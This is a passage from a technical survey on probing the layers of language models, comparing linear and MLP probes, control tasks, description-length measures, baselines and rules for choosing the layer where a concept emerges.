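Li and Subramani interpret the general pattern as the lemma being encoded less linearly in deeper layers. They also acknowledge that the lemma task is harder, with thousands of possible answers compared with eight for inflection, and that rare words account for many of the errors. Some of the MLP's extra accuracy may also come from memorizing words, which a control task can detect.

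An MLP probe can first detect a concept at a later layer than a linear probe does. For inflection at layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe was 91% accurate and the MLP only 67%. A quarter of the way through the model, both were above 95%. If onset is the first layer where accuracy reaches 90%, it is layer 0 for the linear probe and a later layer for the MLP. In principle, an MLP with enough hidden units can copy any linear probe, so the low score reflects the MLP's size or training, not a lack of information at layer 0.

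### Hidden size and rank

Changing only the number of hidden units can move the onset. In the product example, an MLP with one hidden unit is no better than a linear probe, because its output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs and either only rises or only falls as that sum increases. The onset is therefore layer 2 with one hidden unit and layer 1 with two.

Li and colleagues varied the number of hidden units in the probe at every layer of Othello-GPT and found that accuracy rose with more units. They then used the results to ask how many units a probe needs at each layer to reach reasonable accuracy. Comparing this number across layers is more informative than reporting a single onset layer, because it shows how the difficulty of extracting the board changes with depth.

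Rank matters when a probe has many possible answers. A linear probe has one row of weights for each answer. If its rank is limited to k, it must compute every answer's score from the same k weighted sums of the activations. If an early layer spreads a concept over many directions and a later layer concentrates it in a few, a low-rank probe could show a later onset than an unrestricted one.

The MLP that Li and Subramani used has a similar bottleneck, because it has to distinguish 7,848 English lemmas using 64 hidden units. For Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a full linear probe for that many lemmas has about 32 million weights, while the MLP has fewer than 0.8 million, so a nonlinear probe isn't necessarily more powerful than a linear one. The bottleneck may be why the MLP did worse at Llama's last layer, with an accuracy of 56.8% compared with 74.9% for the linear probe. At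 the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP's accuracy was only 7.5%, compared with 53% for the linear probe, which looks more like a failure of training.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, or L2 regularization, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Its effect is easiest to see in the linear regression probe that Li and Subramani used. If the rows of X are activation vectors and y holds the labels, the weights are

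w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two classes are equally common and labeled +1 and −1, and the average activation is zero. Then Xᵀy is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, the difference of means. When λ is close to zero and there are enough examples, w points in the same direction as LDA. When λ is very large, λI dominates XᵀX and w points along the difference of means. A stronger penalty can therefore delay the onset, just as switching from LDA to difference of means can.

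Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, measured the effect of probe regularization in a vision transformer trained to recognize individual gorillas. The probes predicted each animal's sex or age from the average of the model's token vectors. In the second half of the network, varying the strength of the regularization penalty changed the AUROC on unseen gorillas by only 0.008 on average. The effect was visible only in the earliest layers, where a stronger penalty lowered the score.

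A researcher could therefore ignore regularization in this model when reporting the best layer, but not when reporting the onset, because the onset may fall in the early layers, where the signal is weak. Tuning the penalty separately at every layer on validation data reduces the problem.

The choice of objective mattered more. Logistic regression reached a peak AUROC of 0.91 for sex, while difference of means reached 0.77.

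### Training-set size

A linear probe on d numbers can fit any labeling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements, so their probes could probably have fitted random labels perfectly. When the vectors are long and the examples few, even a linear probe has so much capacity that a high score on the training examples is no evidence that a layer encodes a concept.

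A probe can generalize from few examples when the signal is clear. Nolting and colleagues trained probes to classify sex from 46 images, one per adult gorilla, with each image represented by a vector of 768 numbers. Over 32 random choices of images, the probes separated males from females well in the middle and late layers. A weaker signal generally takes more examples to learn, so adding training data should raise the early part of a curve most and move the onset earlier.

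MLP probes often need more data than linear ones. Li and Subramani ran the same two designs on Qwen2.5-7B in six languages. The table shows lemma accuracy halfway through the model, with the languages ordered by the number of words in their datasets.

| Language | Words | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 20,881 | 0.878 | 0.639 |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| English | 54,816 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
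| German | 84,710 | 0.811 | 0.820 |
| French | 115,847 | 0.801 | 0.862 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 0.834 | 0.838 |

The linear probe did better on the two smallest datasets, by 24 points in Turkish, and the MLP matched or beat it on the rest. The languages also differ in grammar and number of lemmas, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. A cleaner test would train both probes on growing subsets of one dataset and check whether the first layer that seems to encode the concept stops changing.

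### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how much capacity a probe should have. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. Let T be the label, R the activations and L the probe's expected log loss on new examples. Then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − L

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen them. No probe can have an expected loss below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information present, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound. At layer 1 of the product example, the activations contain 1 bit about the concept. Logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit, so its bound is zero, while a two-unit MLP can bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1 bit. On this view, restricting the probe only makes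 the estimate worse.

Simple probes are meant to measure what the model has already computed. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* that a nonlinear probe may solve the task itself, in which case its accuracy no longer reflects what the model represents. The model's architecture is another reason to use a linear probe. Attention heads and feed-forward units both begin by taking weighted sums of the normalized residual stream, so the next layer can directly use any feature that a linear probe can read.

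Both arguments have limits when the aim is to name a layer. An ideal probe that read every token position would put every onset at layer 0, because later layers add no information about the input. Its curve would give no information about the model's computation. Linear probes, by contrast, can miss information that the next layer can use. In the product example, no linear probe can find ab in the activations from which layer 2 computes it.

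To test how much a powerful probe computes by itself, Li and colleagues also trained probes on a version of Othello-GPT with random weights. MLP probes had error rates of about 26% on this version, only slightly lower than the 27% to 29% of linear probes. An MLP of this size could not reconstruct the board from the move information in the random model's activations, so its success on the trained model depended on what the model had learned.

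It is useful to run both a linear and a nonlinear probe and look at the gap between them. In the product example, the gap closes at layer 2, where the model writes out the product. For black and white discs in Othello-GPT, the gap grows from 14 percentage points at layer 1 to 24 at layer 6 and never closes. A lasting gap suggests that the model uses a related variable, so the researcher should try other labels before calling the representation nonlinear.

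The right capacity also depends on what the researcher wants to show. A linear probe's success is better evidence that a model has put a concept into an easily usable form by layer N. To argue that earlier layers lack the concept, the researcher needs the strongest probe the data can support, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

### When the choice makes little difference

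Yang and colleagues found that switching from linear probes to MLPs did not affect their conclusions. They gave language models text descriptions of someone turning in a room, such as "Turn to the right by 270 degrees", along with the object visible after each turn. At the end of each instruction, they probed for the direction the person was now facing. The linear probes' accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on text and images, rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. Accuracy was higher overall than in LLaMA2-7B, which was trained only on text.

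In preliminary experiments, MLP probes raised the accuracy for both models. A gain is not surprising, since combining two turns involves products. If a person has turned by an angle α and then turns by β, the cosine of the new direction is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

But Qwen still did better than LLaMA, and its accuracy still rose and fell over the same layers, so Yang and colleagues used linear probes for their main results.

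Their conclusions concern which model is better and where accuracy rises and falls, and don't depend on the layer at which accuracy first crosses a threshold. That layer, the onset, is less robust to the choice of probe. If accuracy rises by 2 percentage points per layer and an MLP adds 6 points at every layer, the curve keeps its shape but the onset comes three layers earlier.

Linear and MLP probes should give similar onsets when the model already stores the concept along a direction, as with inflection in DeBERTa, and there is enough data to train both. They should also agree when accuracy jumps at a single layer, because a small difference in accuracy between the probes then hardly changes the layer at which each crosses the threshold. They are more likely to disagree when the label depends on how two varying features combine, such as a disc's owner and whose turn it is, or when accuracy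 climbs slowly past the threshold.

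## Checking whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe trained on labeled words can score well by memorizing which label goes with which word. This only requires activations that identify the word, which layer 0 already provides. Researchers use control tasks and baselines to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such shortcuts. Adjusting for these estimates can change which layer looks best.

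### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worked mainly with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that has word embeddings at layer 0, followed by two recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks.

They built and used the control task as follows:

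1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is always an adjective.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Test it on new sentences and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

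Grammar doesn't help predict a random tag. The probe has to recognize the word and recall its tag, so it can succeed only on words it saw in training, apart from lucky guesses. The table shows the results for layer 1 of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

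The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLP can also memorize arbitrary tags for most words. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control task shows only that the MLP could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. Even the linear probe memorized many of the arbitrary tags.

### The best layer of ELMo

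Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from layer 1 of ELMo than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers on both measures. They also probed a network with random weights above ELMo's word embeddings. The control accuracies below follow from their other figures.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
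|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, accuracy on the real task is 0.6 points lower at layer 2 than at layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The whole gain in selectivity comes from the control task, where accuracy drops by 6 points.

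Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, because most words usually have the same tag wherever they appear. A probe on layer 1 can use that clue, while a probe on layer 2 may have to rely more on what ELMo has computed about the word's role. Hewitt and Liang offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, and leave open which layer does.

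The reversal doesn't occur with every task and probe. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. With an MLP probe, layer 1 was more accurate (92.5% against 89.5%) and layer 2 was more selective (1.4 against −1.0). With a simpler bilinear probe, layer 1 was both more accurate and more selective.

Selectivity may favor later layers in transformers too. In DeBERTa, a linear probe identified a word's dictionary form much less accurately in deeper layers. If accuracy on the control task also falls with depth, selectivity rises even when accuracy on the real task is flat. Plotting both accuracies, rather than selectivity alone, shows whether this has happened.

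Control accuracy doesn't always change with depth. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small models trained on synthetic tasks such as parity, using control probes trained on labels shuffled across whole sequences. On parity, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, with no pattern across layers. Subtracting a flat curve doesn't change the ranking of the layers.

### Minimum description length

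Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to learn the labels from a layer. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations for every word, while only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both also have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the cost is

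−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label takes almost no bits to send when the probe confidently predicts it correctly. Without a probe, each of the 950,028 training labels in the tagging data takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for a total of 5.2 million bits. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so a fair total must include the bits needed to convey one. Voita and Titov calculate this total, the description length, in two ways.

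The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without one. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the tags from a few examples, most of the later blocks take few bits to encode. A layer gets a longer code if the probe learns slowly from it, even if the final accuracy is the same.

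The variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, because a weight that need not be precise takes fewer bits to describe. If α is the distribution that both sides agree on before training and β is the one after training, the length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, which measures how far training has moved the weights from α. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. Minimizing the total also removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save. At layer 1 of ELMo, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task.

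Both codes therefore combine how well the probe fits the labels with the effort needed to achieve that fit. The online code measures effort by the amount of training data, and the variational code measures it by the size of the probe. The table gives results for ELMo with the same MLP design. Each cell shows the result for the real tags first and the control task second, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

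| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 1 has the shortest code for the real tags by either method, so description length and accuracy both favor layer 1, while selectivity favors layer 2. This difference comes from subtracting the control task. The control code exceeds the real code by more at layer 2 than at layer 1 (509 against 385 for the variational code), so selectivity measured in bits would also favor layer 2. The length of the code for the real tags is the more direct measure of where tags are easiest to extract. Subtraction also raises a layer's score when the layer makes words harder to identify.

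Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one can depend on the sentence. All ten designs still gave the real tags a shorter code. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and trailed by 97.38% to 97.48% with another, while the code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different.

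### Baselines for an onset claim

A claim that a concept first becomes readable at some layer needs at least three baselines, each of which catches a different error.

| Baseline | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The same probe at layer 0 | Crediting later layers with what the words alone reveal |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the model | Crediting training with what any network of that shape would provide |
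| The same probe with shuffled labels | Mistaking luck or unequal class sizes for a signal |

Pimentel and colleagues used a baseline similar to layer 0. They compared BERT's vectors R with fixed word embeddings c(R), which are the same in every sentence, and defined the gain about a label T as

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The gain is the extra information about the label that comes from the rest of the sentence. For English part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag. The estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates reflect probes that learned less well from BERT's vectors. For grammatical relations between words, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages, but never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty.

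A layer-0 baseline can be too weak if the probe reads only the last token, as the ambition probes do. A researcher can instead use the average of all the layer-0 vectors as the baseline, or train a classifier on the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the frequencies of short character sequences in the text, giving less weight to common sequences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) sets a stricter standard in one of its tests of moral concepts, requiring the probe to beat a similar word-based classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

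Probes can also find a convincing onset layer in an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes to predict part-of-speech tags from recurrent networks with two layers above the embeddings. The table compares a network with random weights to a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Network | Labeled data for the probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
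|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Random weights | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| Trained | All | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Trained | 1% | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |

With all the data and a threshold of 92%, both networks have their onset at layer 1. The random network has learned nothing about grammar, but its first layer mixes information about neighboring words into each vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorized combinations of words and their tags. In support, they found that probes could identify neighboring words more accurately from the random network than from any trained one. With 1% of the data, memorizing combinations no longer works. The random network's accuracy then falls from layer 0 onward, while the trained network's still rises at layer 1.

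Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones. On a different tagging dataset, accuracy rose from 91.3% at layer 0 to 95.7% at layer 1 with random weights and 97.8% with trained weights. About two thirds of the rise therefore required no training of that layer. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model than for the trained one, but the online code was shorter for the trained model.

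The same problem arises in transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of movie reviews better than chance from averaged activations of a BERT model with random weights. The paper argues for testing every finding against randomized networks. One variant of this test resets the weights of a single block, which could help show whether training that block caused a rise in the curve.

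Shuffling the labels across examples removes any link between a text and its label. A probe trained on the shuffled labels may still memorize its training examples, but it learns nothing that applies to new ones. If it scores 80% on the test set, that is probably because 80% of the test examples belong to one class.

Shuffling also shows how high a score can get by luck. With 100 test examples split equally between two classes, a probe that only guesses has about a 3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy. Across 32 layers, the chance that at least one does so would be about 60% if the scores were independent. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower but can still be large enough to create a false onset. A researcher can repeat the whole sweep with many different shuffles and record the highest score each time.

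Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether a probe relies on word choice. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that shuffling reduced their probes' accuracy to about 50% at every layer, and concluded that the probes were not themselves learning the concepts. But shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels, so accuracy would fall to about 50% even if the ambition probe relied entirely on words such as "aim" and "million".

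### Limits of control tasks

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a check on probe accuracy, and write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong, because Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure only how well a probe can memorize a label for each word. A selective probe could still rely on sentence length or a token's position.

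A control task that assigns labels by word may not make sense for a concept that belongs to a whole sentence. If a truth probe reads the final period, for example, every statement would get the same label, and any probe would get it right. A more useful control would assign a random label to each city, so that all statements about Paris share a label, and test the probe on new statements about the same cities. This would measure how well the probe can memorize cities.

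*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a shortcut based on position. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

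Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On this task, an MLP probe scored 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with a version that had random weights. The paper also tested a method that replaces the probe with learned vectors placed before the text, which prompt the model itself to output the tag. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for a linear probe. Yet on real tags in the random model, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%. Prompting therefore seems to learn the most by itself when judged by the control task, but the least when judged by the untrained baseline.

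The set of labels affects selectivity too. With two equally common labels, a probe that memorizes nothing still gets half of the control task right, so its selectivity can't exceed 50 points. With 45 tags, selectivity can be much higher. In the grammatical task, Hewitt and Liang's control gave each word one of only three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. An MLP learned these rules slightly better than the real grammar, so its selectivity was negative.

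The amount of training data also affects selectivity. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity for part-of-speech tags by training on fewer sentences, because memorizing a tag for every word takes more examples than learning the general pattern. For the grammatical task, fewer sentences also made the probes much less accurate on the real labels. Selectivity scores can therefore be compared across layers only if the labels and training data are the same.

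### Replies from defenders of powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They see no difference between learning the task and finding information about the labels in the activations, because a probe can learn to predict labels for new examples only if that information is there.

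Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to control tasks, which give each word a random label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table of the tags seen in training, which needs no learned parameters. They also ask why a probe should be bad at memorizing, when memorization is part of knowing a language. Choosing the most selective probe penalizes that ability.

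Pimentel and colleagues also interpret the ELMo results differently. With an MLP probe, layer 2 did no better than the untrained network (97.0% against 97.1%), but Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to argue that layer 2 still contains something learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the tie that the probe was too weak. They accept that a linear probe's small advantage on layer 2 may mean that the information is more accessible there. This matters for layer sweeps, because a claim about where a concept first appears is a claim about accessibility. Their objection is stronger against using selectivity to measure how much information a layer contains than against using it to study how a probe gets its answers.

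*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically that the two sides' measures, selectivity and the gain G, have very similar errors if both use log loss. But Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity in accuracy, and the probe rankings from that version had a correlation of only 0.16 with the rankings from G in English. Switching between accuracy and log loss while keeping the same control gave similarly low correlations, so the choice of score may matter more than the choice of control.

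*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together and keeping only probes for which no other probe is both more accurate and simpler. It also argues for harder tasks, such as working out a sentence's full grammatical structure, because simple labeling tasks reveal little about what BERT adds to plain word embeddings.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. At the best layer, a linear probe was 31.9% accurate, while a probe that uses attention to combine token positions reached 88.0%. The attention probe scored only 28.2% when trained on random labels, and *Reasoning Theater* takes this as a sign that the probe was not learning the task on its own. But random labels can't be worked out from the question, so failing to predict them doesn't show that the probe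 can't work out the real answers. Training the attention probe at layer 0 would be a better test, because it would show how accurately the probe can predict the answers from the tokens alone.

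## Turning an accuracy curve into a layer

Once a researcher has chosen the examples, the probe and the baselines, a sweep gives one score per layer. The researcher then needs a rule for picking a single layer from those scores, and the common rules give different answers for the same curve.

### One curve, several answers

Suppose a small model has layers 0 to 6 and a probe reaches these accuracies:

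| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 78 | 84 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Gain over the previous layer | – | 18 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Five common rules then place the concept anywhere from layer 1 to layer 5.

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| Largest gain over the previous layer | 1 |
| Average layer, weighted by gain (the "expected layer") | 1.8 |
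| First layer to pass 80% | 2 |
| First layer to pass 90% | 4 |
| Highest accuracy | 5 |

The expected layer multiplies each layer number by its gain, adds up the results and divides by the total gain:

(1×18 + 2×6 + 3×4 + 4×3 + 5×1 + 6×0) / 32 = 59/32 ≈ 1.8

The peak is useful for finding the most accurate single probe, and a threshold is useful for finding one that is right 90% of the time. Neither shows where most of the improvement happens. Taking the peak as the layer where the concept "emerges" would give layer 5 here, although layer 1 already accounts for 18 of the 32 points gained.

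Any fixed accuracy threshold is arbitrary, and it makes concepts hard to compare. If accuracy on a difficult concept levels off at 85%, it never passes a 90% threshold, however early it levels off. A researcher can instead set the threshold as a share of the total rise in accuracy. In the example, the halfway point of the rise is 76%, which the curve passes at layer 1. But this rule would also give an onset to a concept whose accuracy rises only from 50% to 54%, so it needs a minimum rise as well.

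### The expected layer and the center of gravity

The expected layer comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language software tagged parts of speech, then analyzed the grammar, then found names, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues used two measures to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

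For the first measure, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h₀ to h_L are a token's vectors at each layer, and γ is a learned scale. The weights s are also learned. They are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as a distribution over layers. Its mean is the center of gravity:

center of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

The second measure uses a series of probes, where probe ℓ may mix only layers 0 to ℓ. The gain from adding layer ℓ, and the expected layer, are

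Δ_ℓ = Score(probe ℓ) − Score(probe ℓ−1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

A cumulative probe can use all earlier layers, so its score shouldn't fall as layers are added, but accuracy can fall from one layer to the next when each layer has its own probe. If the accuracies of separate probes at layers 0 to 3 were 60, 90, 90 and 70, the gains would be 30, 0 and −20, and the formula would give an expected layer of −3.

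With a_ℓ as the score at layer ℓ, some algebra turns the expected layer into

Σ (a_L − a_ℓ) / (a_L − a₀)

where the sum runs over every layer before the last. In the invented curve, the shortfalls from the final 92% are 32, 14, 8, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 59. The expected layer is therefore the area between the curve and its final height, divided by the total rise. This makes it sensitive to the final score, which enters every term. If a 32-layer model had the same shortfalls and no others, one extra point at the last layer would move the expected layer from 1.8 to 2.8.

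The center of gravity has other weaknesses. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of 12, which could be misread as evidence that the concept is located in the middle layers. If half the weight is on layer 2 and half on layer 10, the center is layer 6, which the probe doesn't use. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, point out that the center matches the peak of the weights only when their distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

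Tenney and colleagues found that the tasks followed roughly the classical order in BERT, but their two measures put the tasks at quite different depths. In the 24-layer model, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Their explanation is that shallow clues are enough for many examples, so the score rises early, and the harder examples need later layers. The pipeline claim is therefore about the order of the tasks, and gives little information about which layer of BERT performs any one of them.

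### Disputes about the pipeline

Even the order of the tasks depends on the examples. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the expected-layer analysis on seven tasks with the 12-layer BERT. They also recorded context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that a label concerns. In "the report that the committee wrote", linking "report" to "wrote" spans more tokens than linking "the" to "report". For four of the tasks, including coreference and grammatical dependencies, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

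Slobodkin and colleagues then compared dependencies with named entities. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within every range of context lengths. But their expected layer is higher than that of names if all the dependencies span nine or more tokens and all the names span three to five, because the comparison is then between long contexts and short ones.

By choosing the mix of context lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so about 96% of them could not be produced, and some of the order seems to stay the same whatever lengths are chosen. The count also allows extreme mixes that no ordinary dataset would have. In a more realistic test, they gave both tasks in a pair the same mix, taken from one of them. This shrank the gap between two tasks by 0.73 layers, or 86%,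 in one case, and reversed the order of some pairs.

Results for other languages are similarly mixed. De Vries and colleagues found roughly the classical order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, a version trained on 104 languages. The weights for multilingual BERT always peaked at an earlier layer than those for the Dutch model. In part-of-speech tagging, all 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, correctly tagged the same 85% of the test tokens, so the best layer depended on the other 1,720.

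Among those tokens, scores for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose over the first six layers and then mostly stayed level. Scores for verbs rose for more layers than scores for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in later layers. A single layer for "part of speech" averages over these patterns, so accuracy could peak at a later layer in a dataset with more verbs.

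Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reject the layered account more broadly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They re-examined the earlier probes and found the evidence for a clean separation by layer inconclusive. Their own probe also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, where they found stronger regularities than in depth alone.

Later work has examined the question in newer models. Li and Subramani studied 25 models. In one version of the study, titled *Echoes of BERT*, they probed eight tasks and reported that the order persists, with syntax in early layers, meaning and entities in the middle, and discourse later. The abstract of the version published in 2026 covers only word identity and inflection. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) repeats the surface–syntax–meaning order as background but adds that it varies with architecture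 and method of analysis.

Some curves are too flat to locate a task at a particular layer. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a part-of-speech classifier trained on features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a small number of active features. At three layers from 2 to 30, its accuracy was 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87. Its macro F1, which weights rare and common tags equally, was 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81. Accuracy was highest at the middle layer and macro F1 at the last, both by small margins.

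### Conditioning on the word itself

A probe can usually identify a word's part of speech from the word alone, so researchers often subtract the accuracy at layer 0 from the accuracy at each later layer. But this penalizes a later layer for losing information that the word already supplies. Suppose a probe reaches 85% accuracy on layer 0 alone, 80% on layer 10 alone, and 95% on both together. Subtraction gives layer 10 a score of −5 points, although adding it to layer 0 raises accuracy by 10 points.

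Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure the second quantity. Let B be the layer-0 vector and h_ℓ the vector at the layer under study. They train one probe on both vectors joined end to end, and one on B joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the input the same size:

conditional gain = Perf([B; h_ℓ]) − Perf([B; 0])

If performance is the negative log loss, this estimates conditional usable information, the amount by which h_ℓ lowers the loss of a permitted probe that already has B:

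I_V(h_ℓ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h_ℓ)

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes. The table shows the results in bits.

| Property | Subtracting layer 0: layer 1 | Subtracting layer 0: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
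| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning, which gives both probes the word, halves ELMo layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Part of that lead therefore comes from word identity being easier to read from layer 1, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But layer 1 still leads, so layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it is the better source of tags.

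Conditioning made more difference in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers when measured by subtraction, but with conditioning, the information beyond what the word itself provides lasted into much deeper layers. Most of what faded was therefore information that layer 0 already had. Conditioning did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment, so the correction matters most for labels that can nearly be determined from the word alone.

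### Gains over the previous layer

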